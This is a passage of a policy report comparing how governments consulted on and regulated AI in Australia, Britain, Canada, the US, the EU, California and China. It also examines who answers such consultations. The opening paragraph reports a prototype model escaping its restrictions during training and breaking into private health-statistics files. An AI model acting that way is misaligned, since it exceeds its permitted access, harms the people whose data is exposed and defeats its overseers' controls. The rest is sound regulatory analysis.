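The government changed direction again after a hacking incident. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training and broke into a section of an Australian health statistics website that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

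On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new AI safety regulator and compulsory duties for companies that develop the most advanced models. These companies would have to assess risks, strengthen their security, report incidents and submit their models to outside evaluation. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the package as a response to the breach. A day later it emerged that ministers were also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*.

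Officials were already preparing the AI bill that Albanese had promised for early 2027. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* (2026) describes their task as designing and legislating an Australian AI standard, which at that stage emphasised data centres and copyright. The government has so far committed to new safety duties without setting a date for introducing them, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

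Respondents in 2023 asked for guardrails on powerful models, and three years later they may get part of what they wanted. According to the record, the proposal came from the breach rather than from their responses. The employer in the earlier example would still face no new duties, because the proposal covers only companies that develop the most advanced models.

Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that Australian officials answered requests for specialised oversight by appointing a temporary expert group, which then helped to develop the guardrails. Their 2025 conclusion that Australia had not really changed policy in response to comments therefore seems too harsh about the government's first response. It is fairer about the lasting effect, because the group stopped work in September 2024 and the government dropped the guardrails a little over a year later.

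### Britain's missing bill

In a white paper of March 2023, Britain's Conservative government proposed to give existing regulators a set of principles, such as safety and fairness, and to pass no new AI law at first. More than 400 people and organisations responded in writing to the consultation. In February 2024 the government confirmed this approach for most uses of AI. It expected that developers of the most capable general-purpose models would eventually need binding duties, but it set no date for them because it thought it was too early to legislate while the risks were poorly understood.

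Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies that build such models. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative programme, it said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but did not list a specific bill (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). For a time, ministers answered questions about the bill by promising to consult on it.

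AI legislation was conspicuously absent from the next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, according to IAPP's *King’s Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper reported in *The King’s Speech 2026* (2026) that ministers had put AI measures into bills on other subjects. One bill would create a legal framework for police use of facial recognition. Another would let businesses test new products, including AI, under temporarily relaxed rules.

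Lack of parliamentary time is a weak explanation for the failure to introduce the planned laws on AI models. The government announced 37 bills, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026), and one of them loosened rules for testing AI. Ministers had time for legislation on AI but gave other measures priority over duties on powerful models.

Competition and the alliance with Washington fit the timing of Britain's missing bill better than changes in leadership or the 2023 consultation responses. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and because they feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. This evidence is weaker than Australia's, where the responsible minister later gave this explanation on the record. The change of government does not explain the missing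 bill, because the new government had promised it, and the later change of prime minister came after the King's Speech had left it out. The 2023 responses are largely irrelevant because they concerned a white paper that proposed no such bill.

Labour has so far not delivered the law it promised on what the most powerful AI models can do. The consultation on chatbots that the government opened in December 2026 deals with illegal content, so it does not replace that law.

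### Canada consulted after its bill had died

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as one of three parts of a larger bill, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada’s National AI Strategy*. The act would have placed duties on companies that build or operate high-impact AI systems, but it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Critics complained that the government had not held a public consultation before introducing it. As a result, many objections that officials might have addressed while drafting came up only when Parliament was already examining the text.

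The technology sector objected that the act might be more restrictive than the EU's AI law, according to DLA Piper (2026). In January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed all unfinished bills, including this one. Lack of time only partly explains the act's failure, because Parliament had already had two and a half years to pass it, and the government elected that spring could have reintroduced it.

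Instead, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, opened a consultation on a national strategy that ran from 1 to 31 October 2025. More than 11,300 people took part, and a task force produced 28 reports, according to the AI Governance Tracker. Officials used AI software to help summarise the replies. The Government of Canada's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI Strategy* (2026) lists transparent governance, risk-based regulation and liability laws among the themes.

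The strategy followed on 4 June 2026. The law firm Miller Thomson (2026) wrote that general AI legislation was "for now, not contemplated". Lawyers interviewed by Mach (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* said the government planned to spread safeguards across several laws, including measures on privacy and the protection of children. This counts as a decision about the form of regulation and as a refusal, at least "for now", to introduce a single AI law. The government had so far only promised the separate laws.

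The consultation had no clear effect on these plans. Counsel Public Affairs, a lobbying and communications firm, points out that the strategy's regulatory measures were all under discussion in the previous Parliament, before anyone had answered Solomon's questions. The published themes do not show an effect either, because a government can regulate according to risk through one law or several.

DLA Piper attributes the change to competition, arguing that a law stricter than the EU's seemed untenable for a middle power that wants to attract and keep AI companies. This is a law firm's interpretation, but it fits a strategy that commits C$7.8 billion to AI while leaving most new duties for later. The change of government also mattered, because it let ministers drop the old bill without defeating it. Prorogation had already removed the bill, so they never had to explain a withdrawal.

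### America's inquiry into open models

The first American consultation was narrower and concerned the publication of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run or alter the model, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copies back. In October 2023 President Biden ordered officials to consult on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, took comments until 27 March 2024. Aaronson and Moreno counted 326 comments, while NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) gives the total as 332.

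The agency reported on 30 July that it had too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be. It advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the models then available. According to the NTIA (2024) fact sheet, officials would collect evidence on particular risks, set thresholds that would signal a possible change of policy, and restrict access to models if their evaluation justified it.

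This was more useful than Britain's promise to keep monitoring the copyright market, because a threshold gives officials a test for acting. But NTIA left others to set the thresholds and gave no date for doing so. It also acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. NTIA gave reasons for recommending against restrictions on existing models, but deferred the question indefinitely for future ones. Of all the cases here, that deferral comes closest to inaction sanctioned by a consultation, since NTIA based its findings largely on the consultation. However, NTIA could only advise the president.

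It is also unclear how much the comments mattered. Aaronson and Moreno criticised the agency for not showing how the comments had influenced the report. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, credited the open comment process with informing NTIA's analysis, but the group had urged the agency to protect open models and got the result it wanted, so its praise is weak evidence. The agency published no draft, so nobody can compare the report with an earlier version. That comparison is possible in Colombia, the third country in Aaronson and Moreno's study, where officials published a draft AI roadmap and received 73 responses. They issued the final version six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and no indication of what had changed.

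A change of president then cut NTIA's plan short. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than six months after the report. His administration later encouraged developers to release open models, which matched NTIA's advice against restrictions but gave officials little reason to prepare any.

### Why the AI Action Plan was a decision

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump issued his own, which gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for American dominance in AI. In February, the White House asked the public what the plan should contain, and it received about 10,000 comments by mid-March. It published the plan on 23 July, with more than 90 proposed actions on regulation, infrastructure and foreign policy.

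Few of these actions bound companies directly. Most told federal agencies what to do, and many would need further steps, such as revising guidance or changing the conditions on government grants. The plan still counts as a decision because the government had asked which policies to pursue and then chose some. It rejected new general duties on developers, arguing that heavy regulation would hold the industry back, and assigned much of the work to named agencies. Opponents knew what the government had chosen and whom to hold responsible.

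A fast decision does not show that respondents influenced it. Trump had set the aim before asking for comments, so the public could affect the contents of the plan much more easily than its direction. The plan also did not address copyright, although OpenAI and Google had used the consultation to ask the government to protect AI training on copyrighted works, and creative groups had objected.

Competition with China and support from the technology industry pushed American policy in the same direction as the president's own views, so the effects of the three are hard to separate. The change of president clearly mattered, since the new administration discarded the framework NTIA had been working under. Lack of time in Congress was irrelevant, because the White House could publish a plan without a statute.

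### Elections and American pressure

The slower processes all faced a change in power. Husic worked on Australian regulation for almost two years before he lost his post. Canada's bill spent 31 months in Parliament. Britain's Conservatives lost office five months after answering their consultation, and Biden's party lost the presidency less than four months after NTIA reported. Trump's plan took six months from order to publication, all under one administration.

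A slow consultation leaves more time for the politicians who started it to lose office or change their minds. Speed may also reflect how much a government wants a policy, as it seems to have with the social media bans in Australia and Britain.

Worry about competition and American opinion appears in all three countries that planned a law, but the three cases are not independent evidence for this explanation, because each government had to respond to the same change in Washington after Trump returned to office in January 2025. The explanation could also fit either outcome, since the prospect of investment can be used to argue for or against regulation. In Australia, it was an argument against regulating AI in 2025, but when Albanese's government announced its safety duties in November 2026, it argued that they would build trust and attract investment.

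## Do legal deadlines and rule-making powers produce decisions?

The departments that consulted on AI laws in Australia, Britain and Canada had no legal deadline and could not pass the laws themselves. Other public bodies that consulted in the EU, California and Britain had both a legal duty to write detailed rules and the power to do so. All of them finished their rules, although California's regulator was three years late. Chinese regulators had no legal deadline and finished faster than any of them. The EU postponed another part of its AI law six days before it was due to apply, so a deadline may last only as long as lawmakers support it.

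### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires companies that supply general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to document their models, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The Act states these duties only in general terms, so it called for a code of practice with specific steps by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began. Signing is voluntary but gives a company a simple way to show that it is obeying the Act.

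The Act also allowed the European Commission to write common rules itself if there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025. A company that disliked the drafts therefore had little to gain from blocking them. In Britain's copyright consultation, by contrast, disagreement left the existing law in place.

The Commission's AI Office ran the process. In July 2024 it invited people to take part, and it received nearly 430 submissions to an initial consultation. Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society joined the opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. They divided into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and the other three on identifying systemic risks, reducing them by technical means and managing them inside companies.

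The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups, and these chairs wrote the text. When the European Commission set up the process, it explained that participants could comment at each round of meetings or in writing within two weeks. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second about five weeks later. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs acknowledged that the short interval had limited them mainly to clarifying and adding detail. Participants had until 15 January to comment, a period that included Christmas. The third draft followed in March 2025. The final code appeared on 10 July, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties took effect.

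Some commitments became weaker during drafting. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every developer of the most advanced models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers might consider. The final code has a fixed list of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must still consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks.

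The third draft expected developers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their dataset suppliers had respected copyright opt-outs. The final code dropped this, but a developer that signs must make its own web crawler obey robots.txt. Crawlers must also avoid websites known for piracy, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

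IAPP also reports that industry groups mostly found the code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. Each side has a reason to complain whatever the result, so complaints from both do not prove that the text is balanced. The drafters could defend their treatment of discrimination by citing the Act, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, because much weaker models can discriminate too. They could not defend the change on suppliers' data in the same way, because the Act's copyright duty covers all general-purpose models.

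Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does. The code therefore counts as a decision even though one of the largest developers rejected it.

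### How the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI

Another part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Companies that supply these systems must manage the risks the systems pose, use suitable data and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to start a year later.

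The duties depended on technical standards that were not ready. A company might know, for example, that it had to test its hiring software for accuracy but not which tests would be enough. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* says businesses were worried about the lack of standards and guidelines. The standards bodies had missed their 2025 target, and the Commission missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

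The Commission held a four-week call for evidence in September and October 2025 on simplifying several digital laws. In November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included a delay to the duties for high-risk AI systems. Under that proposal, the duties would have started once the Commission confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, or on a final date if that had not happened by then. The European Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates, which give companies more certainty but do not guarantee that the standards will be ready in time.

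| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The old deadline had thus led lawmakers to make a decision, which was to postpone. Besides relaxing the law, the package banned further uses of AI and strengthened the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

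Civil society groups called the wider Digital Omnibus a rollback of digital rights. The delay harms people whom these systems assess. For example, an applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects in spring 2027 will not have the protections that lawmakers had promised for August 2026. Supporters of the delay answered that companies could not build reliable compliance systems until they knew what the standards required, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this as the official reasoning.

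The missing standards were a real problem that anyone could verify. But dozens of European business leaders had also asked for a pause in July 2025, and the EU wanted to make its companies more competitive. The missing standards may have caused the delay, or they may have given lawmakers a respectable reason to give industry what it wanted. Lawmakers identified what was missing and deferred the rules to a new start date.

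### California missed one deadline and met another

In November 2020 California voters approved a law that created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) and ordered it to adopt rules in 15 areas by 1 July 2022. The agency had adopted none by that date and had completed rules in 12 areas by March 2023, according to the state appeal court's opinion in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court of Sacramento County* (Duarte, 2024). The three remaining areas were automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits.

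The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, sued the CPPA over the missed deadline. It asked a judge to make the agency finish the rules promptly and, to give businesses more time, to postpone enforcement until a year after the last rule was ready. The trial judge agreed that the agency had missed a binding deadline but did not order it to write the remaining rules. He delayed enforcement of each new rule for a year, but the appeal court reversed that order. Missing the deadline therefore had little legal consequence for the agency.

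The California Privacy Protection Agency published its first draft on automated decisions in November 2023 and revised it in February 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Privacy Protection Agency announced approval of regulations on CCPA updates*. Formal consultation did not begin until 22 November 2024, and the agency extended it to 19 February 2025 after the Los Angeles wildfires. Staff counted more than 1,600 pages of comments, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Stall on Automated Decision-Making Technology Rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency* (2025).

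Opening the formal consultation also set a new deadline. The CPPA had one year to send a finished package to the state office that checks regulations, or it would have to start again. In April 2025 the board considered several narrower versions and told staff to reduce the rules' scope and cost, according to Privacy World's *The Future for California's Latest Generation of Privacy Regulations Is Uncertain* (2025). On 1 May, staff returned with a much shorter list of duties.

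| Subject | Draft of November 2024 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Role of people | Covered technology that substantially helps a person decide | Cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement |
| Types of decision | Included insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services | Cover lending, housing, education, work and healthcare |
| Behavioural advertising | Covered | Not covered |
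| Notice after an unfavourable decision | Required | Not required |
| Policies and training to prevent discrimination | Required for some uses | Optional |

Suppose an employer in Fresno uses software to score 300 job applicants. The earlier draft could have applied even if a recruiter made the final choice with substantial help from the scores. The final rules do not apply if the recruiter knows how to interpret a score, reviews it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to overrule it. They do apply if the recruiter simply rejects everyone below a certain score. In that case, the employer must tell applicants about the software in advance and, if they ask, explain how it used the result.

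The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* put the whole package's direct cost to businesses at $4.835 billion over ten years, down from $9.725 billion. That drop exaggerates how much the agency cut from the rules on automated decisions, because cybersecurity audits account for 71% of the remaining cost. Part of the drop also came from correcting an assumption about work that companies already had to do. A better measure is the 83% fall in first-year costs for automated decisions alone, which Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports. The agency estimated that 5,233 businesses, about 10% of those subject to the state's privacy law, would have to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

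Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer organisation, called the narrower scope and the loss of key protections disappointing and argued that the agency had ample authority to go further. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported that the chair of the agency's board, Jennifer Urban, said the rules had been cut "to the bone", while fellow board member Alastair Mactaggart still thought them too broad. The board nevertheless voted unanimously to put them out for a second consultation.

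That consultation drew another 575 pages from 70 commenters but led to no substantive changes. Staff said the draft struck "an appropriate balance" between privacy and business needs, according to the National Law Review's *California Privacy Regulator Moves to Finalize Long-Awaited CCPA Regulations*. The board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, and the state office approved them in September.

In its statement of reasons, the CPPA said it made the cuts to respond to comments, match laws elsewhere and simplify compliance "at this time". It said it might return to the definitions but gave no date, so in effect it adopted a narrow rule and postponed the rest.

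The one-year limit may have contributed to the cuts. According to Privacy World, board members seemed to agree that they needed to finish on time and could build on the rules later. But they were also worried about costs and lawsuits, and Governor Gavin Newsom had written that he was pleased they were narrowing the rules. These pressures all favoured a smaller package, so nobody can say how much the deadline added.

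### Ofcom finished early but postponed some measures

Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. It requires social networks, search engines and similar services to protect users from illegal content, such as fraud and child sexual abuse material. The Act left the details to Ofcom, which had to consult the public and then publish codes of practice, as SCL's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act* (2024) explains.

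Ofcom published its proposals within weeks and closed the consultation on 23 February 2024. It issued the final codes on 16 December, four months before its legal deadline, according to DataGuidance's *UK*. The codes then went to Parliament, where either House could object. Neither did, and the codes came into force in March 2025.

The Act gave Ofcom a strong reason to finish, because the services' main duties on illegal content could not start or be enforced until the codes were in force. California's agency also had no rule on automated decisions to enforce until it wrote one, but it still took years. It was a new organisation writing rules in many areas at once, whereas Ofcom was an established regulator that had started preparing for the role before the Act passed.

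SCL reports that Ofcom strengthened some parts of the codes after considering the responses. It also postponed other measures, including:

- bans on accounts that share child sexual abuse material
- plans for emergencies such as the riots of August 2024
- automated matching to find known terrorist content and intimate images shared without consent
- the use of AI to detect illegal material

Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom publishes final illegal harms codes* (2024) says that Ofcom planned to consult on these in spring 2025. It opened that consultation at the end of June.

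The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, objected that the first codes contained no measures aimed specifically at illegal content about suicide and self-harm. Ofcom replied that the codes were a first edition that it would strengthen. This was easier to accept than California's promise that it might revisit its definitions, because Ofcom said which measures it would consider next and when it would consider them. It could also enforce the first measures while it worked on the others. In the meantime, people went without protection that the later measures might have given them.

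### China moved quickly without a deadline

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, published draft rules on generative AI for public comment on 11 April 2023. No law had set a deadline for the final version, but the agency released it with six other central government bodies on 13 July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called the turnaround unusually quick.

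Regulators relaxed the draft considerably in those three months. They replaced a requirement that AI output be true and accurate, which no chatbot developer could guarantee, with a requirement to take effective measures to improve accuracy. They also removed a duty to verify users' real identities and a restriction on profiling them, according to Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China were exempted, as Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* explains. But services still had to uphold "core socialist values", so the changes made the rules easier for companies to follow without loosening political control over what chatbots produce.

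Three Chinese lawyers, Duan, Cai and Jin, attribute the substantial revisions to public feedback. This is plausible because several changes removed duties that companies would have found costly or impossible. But the regulator did not publish the comments, so outsiders cannot compare them with the final text. The ministries for industry and for science, which co-issued the rules, also had their own reasons to want them lighter.

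China later used a similar process for rules requiring visible labels on much AI-generated material and identifying information inside the files. Regulators published a draft in September 2024 and the final rules in March 2025, and the rules took effect that September. Britain took longer than that to promise a taskforce on labelling.

Chinese regulators could act quickly partly because they faced no opposition party, free press or independent courts. Their record shows that a body with enough power and political backing can reach decisions without a legal deadline. The record provides little evidence that people accepted those decisions, since critics had few safe ways to reject them.

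### What deadlines changed

| Rule | Legal deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 May 2025 | Published ten weeks late |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk AI | 2 August 2026 | Postponed by 16 months |
| California's automated decision rules | 1 July 2022, then one year from formal notice in November 2024 | Missed the first date by three years; met the second |
| Ofcom's codes on illegal content | April 2025 | Published four months early |
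| China's generative AI rules | None | Published three months after the draft |

In the EU, California and Britain, the body with a legal duty to produce rules eventually did so, despite strong disagreement among respondents. This differs greatly from the open-ended consultations on copyright and AI models. However, these cases cannot show how much a deadline raises the odds of a decision, since they are known because they produced something. A fair test would also include rules that a law required but nobody wrote.

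Part of the reason is that lawmakers or voters had already answered the hardest question, which was whether to impose a duty at all. Ofcom consulted on how social networks should meet their duties about illegal content, and the EU's working groups consulted on how AI developers should comply with copyright law. British ministers, by contrast, asked whether copyright law should change. Even with the power to change it by regulation, they would still have had to choose between the two industries.

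Deadlines affected timing more clearly, but mainly where missing one had a consequence. California's first deadline had no effective penalty, and the agency missed it by years. Missing the second would have forced the agency to repeat months of work, and it met that deadline. In Europe, the duties on model developers were about to start, and the Commission could have replaced a failed code with its own rules. To produce a decision, a deadline also has to require one, and Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act required only a report on copyright and AI.

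The evidence that deadlines changed the content of the rules is weaker. The EU's chairs said lack of time had limited their second draft, and California's board was keen to finish within its year. Ofcom postponed some measures although it still had four months before its deadline. However, Chinese regulators cut their draft heavily with no legal deadline, and the EU's code lost some commitments between its second draft and its final version, when the drafters were already running late. Business pressure and practical objections could have led to many of the same cuts even with more time.

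A legal deadline also binds a regulator much more firmly than it binds the lawmakers who set it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and then replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes as narrower in *A view from DC*, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day that businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decisions.

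## Who answers consultations on AI, and who influences the result?

California's privacy agency and the drafters of the EU's code both cut duties that companies had objected to, but the timing alone does not show that the objections caused the cuts. A group can stand out in a consultation because it sends most of the replies, supplies most of the evidence, or has leaders who can talk to ministers in private. Different groups tend to have these advantages. Individuals sent three-quarters of the comments in one American consultation on AI, and universities and civil society groups cite more sources than businesses do. In Europe and Australia, most complaints about private access concerned large AI companies.

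### Who replies

Aaronson and Moreno compared the American inquiry into open model weights, Australia's 2023 consultation on responsible AI and Colombia's consultation on its AI roadmap. They listed everyone whose comments the governments had published and grouped these commenters by how they described themselves.

| Who replied | Australia (447 published submissions) | United States (326 comments) |
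|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 36% | 74% |
| Companies | 24% | 9% |
| Universities, think tanks and research groups | 15% | 8% |
| Charities and other non-profits | 14% | 5% |
| Trade associations | 7% | 3% |
| Government bodies | 1% | 0% |
| Other | 3% | 1% |

Colombia's figures are not directly comparable with those from the United States because Colombia's online form asked people which sector they worked in. A professor writing in a private capacity would probably count as "academia" in Colombia and as an individual in the United States. Of the 73 people who replied to the Colombian form, 58% came from academia, 25% from the private sector and 4% from civil society organisations.

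The three governments also differed in how easy they made it to take part. Colombia's ministry published its draft two days before the consultation opened, did not attach it to the call for comments, and closed the form after little more than a week. The American notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Australia allowed two months and held a virtual town hall that 345 people joined. During those two months, a public inquiry reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully claimed money back from people on welfare. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made Australians more eager to comment.

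They conclude that governments hear mainly from policy insiders. That is plausible for Colombia, but harder to establish for the United States, where most respondents were individuals and a third of those individuals gave no name. They also criticise all three governments because less than 1% of each population replied, a test that almost any national consultation would fail. The main problem is that respondents are volunteers, and even a million volunteers may not reflect a country's opinions as well as a well-chosen sample of 1,500 people can.

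Counting respondents also gives very different replies equal weight. A trade association that speaks for hundreds of companies appears once in the table, as does an anonymous artist.

Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials had used the comments they received. The American official in charge said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns", but did not say what they were. Colombia's ministry told the researchers that its technical staff had analysed the comments and added relevant contributions to the final roadmap, but the roadmap does not mark any such changes. Australia's government gave the fullest account and responded to points from particular submissions. This evidence comes from what officials published, so it is better at showing that they gave poor feedback than that they ignored people, because an official can change a paragraph in response to a comment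 without mentioning it.

### Why some groups organise and others do not

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to defend their interests. Each member gains only a little from a campaign and will enjoy the benefit whether or not they help, so most people leave the work to others. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily.

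Suppose a rule would cost ten companies $10 million each and save ten million consumers $20 each. Consumers would gain $200 million, twice what the companies would lose. But few people will spend an evening writing to a regulator to save $20, while each company can sensibly pay a lawyer for months.

Olson added that a large group can organise if it offers members something else they want. Songwriters, for example, join collecting societies to receive royalties, so when a government proposes to change copyright law, they already have an organisation with staff, money and a mailing list. People who would like cheaper or better AI tools have no such organisation. In consultations on copyright, both the AI companies and the creative industries are therefore well organised, and officials may hear little from anyone else.

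### What a majority of respondents shows

Because people choose whether to reply, the share of replies in favour of a measure can differ greatly from the share of the population in favour. In an invented country of one million people, creators make up 5% of the population, and 95% of them want AI companies to buy licences. Everyone else is evenly divided. When the government consults, 1% of creators reply, compared with 0.01% of other people. If those who reply hold the same mix of views as the rest of their group, about 88% of replies favour licences, compared with about 52% of the population.

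| | Creators | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People who support licensing | 47,500 | 475,000 | 522,500 (52%) |
| Replies | 500 | 95 | 595 |
| Replies that support licensing | 475 | 47.5 | 522.5 (88%) |

Support is 88% among respondents but 52% in the population because creators are a hundred times as likely as other people to reply. They make up 5% of the population and 84% of respondents. The gap exists even though nobody has lied, copied a template or replied twice. If everyone became ten times as likely to reply, the government would receive 5,950 replies, but support among respondents would still be 88%.

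The size of the error depends on how much the two groups disagree. If 80% of the other people had supported licensing, support would have been 93% among respondents and 81% in the population. The respondents would have been just as unusual, but their replies would still have shown which side had the majority. An official who sees only the replies cannot tell which of these two cases applies.

A survey can measure public opinion separately from a consultation. In November 2026 the Australian Recording Industry Association released a poll of 1,524 adults by the pollster RedBridge. *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 78% wanted to keep the rule that AI companies need permission to use creative work, and 9% wanted to remove it. Support for keeping the rule was at least 65% in every age, gender, income and education group. Among the third of respondents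 who favoured training AI models in Australia, 71% wanted to keep the rule.

RedBridge weighted the results by characteristics such as age, location, education and income, and gave a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points. The recording industry had an interest in the result, but the majority is too large for sampling error to explain. The poll suggests that most Australians agreed with the musicians, writers and publishers who campaigned for permission. Self-selection does not prove that a campaign is unrepresentative, but it is a reason to check. Volunteer responses to Britain's consultation on children's online safety overstated parents' support for an age limit, but a representative panel still found a large majority in favour.

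The poll does not fully settle where Australians stand, although the recording association's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, said it "settles" the matter. It asked people to choose between keeping and removing the permission rule, so it does not show what they would think of a scheme that paid creators but made them opt out if they wanted to refuse. Ministers were considering schemes of roughly that kind. The poll also cannot show how much investment people would give up to keep the rule, although 78% rejected national security as a reason for an exemption.

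### Who supplies the evidence

Officials say they care more about the content of comments than their number. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who particularly valued comments with data and technical recommendations. An organisation that supplies most of the evidence might therefore have more influence than thousands of people who state a preference.

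Tran and colleagues measured who supplies evidence about AI. They selected 40 dockets, run by ten agencies, from 208 search results in the US government's official journal. These dockets had received 13,698 comments. The researchers excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages. They then removed campaign duplicates, files without readable text and supplementary attachments such as news articles, which left 2,664 comments.

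Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the excluded comments, so the filtering removed at least three-quarters of what individuals sent. The researchers excluded short comments because earlier work had found that such comments seldom contain much substance. But their results describe people and organisations that write at length, and offer little evidence about the ordinary person who sends a paragraph.

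The researchers then used a language model to find every sentence that cited a source and match it to its link, footnote or reference. To test the model, they marked up 101 comments by hand and compared the results. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its extractions that were correct with the share of real citations it found. The researchers sorted about 26,500 citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. More than half were websites.

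A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. At the same length, other commenters supplied the following number of citations for every one from a business:

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 |
| Trade association | 1.7 |
| Individual | 0.6 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, possibly because companies leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

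More than half of the organisations that commented cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of these self-citations. The 38 included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses and 9 universities. Promoting one's own research therefore seems to be a habit of particular organisations more than of industry as a whole.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the way well-resourced participants can gain control over a regulator's decision through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. Tran and colleagues found little sign that AI companies were doing this through citations in public comments.

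*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, reached a different conclusion. The researchers collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 American agencies on all subjects between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to identify the main concern behind each claim. Economic costs and benefits were the main concern in 63% of industry's claims, and legal authority was the main concern in 67% of law firms' claims. Agencies have to address both, because the White House reviews the costs of major rules and courts review their legality. Individuals spread their claims over many subjects. The researchers read this pattern as large-scale support for Wagner's theory.

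The two studies measured different things, so both results may be right. A company can tell a regulator, without citing anything, that a testing requirement would cost it $3 million a year, and perhaps nobody else has the figures to check this. Counting citations misses such information, which may be the most valuable a company has. But evidence that companies write about costs does not show that regulators believe them.

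### Do comments change rules?

Tran and colleagues could not measure whether those who supplied evidence also had influence, because many of the AI dockets they studied never led to a regulation. The best evidence on influence comes from American rules on other subjects, where researchers can compare a draft with the final text.

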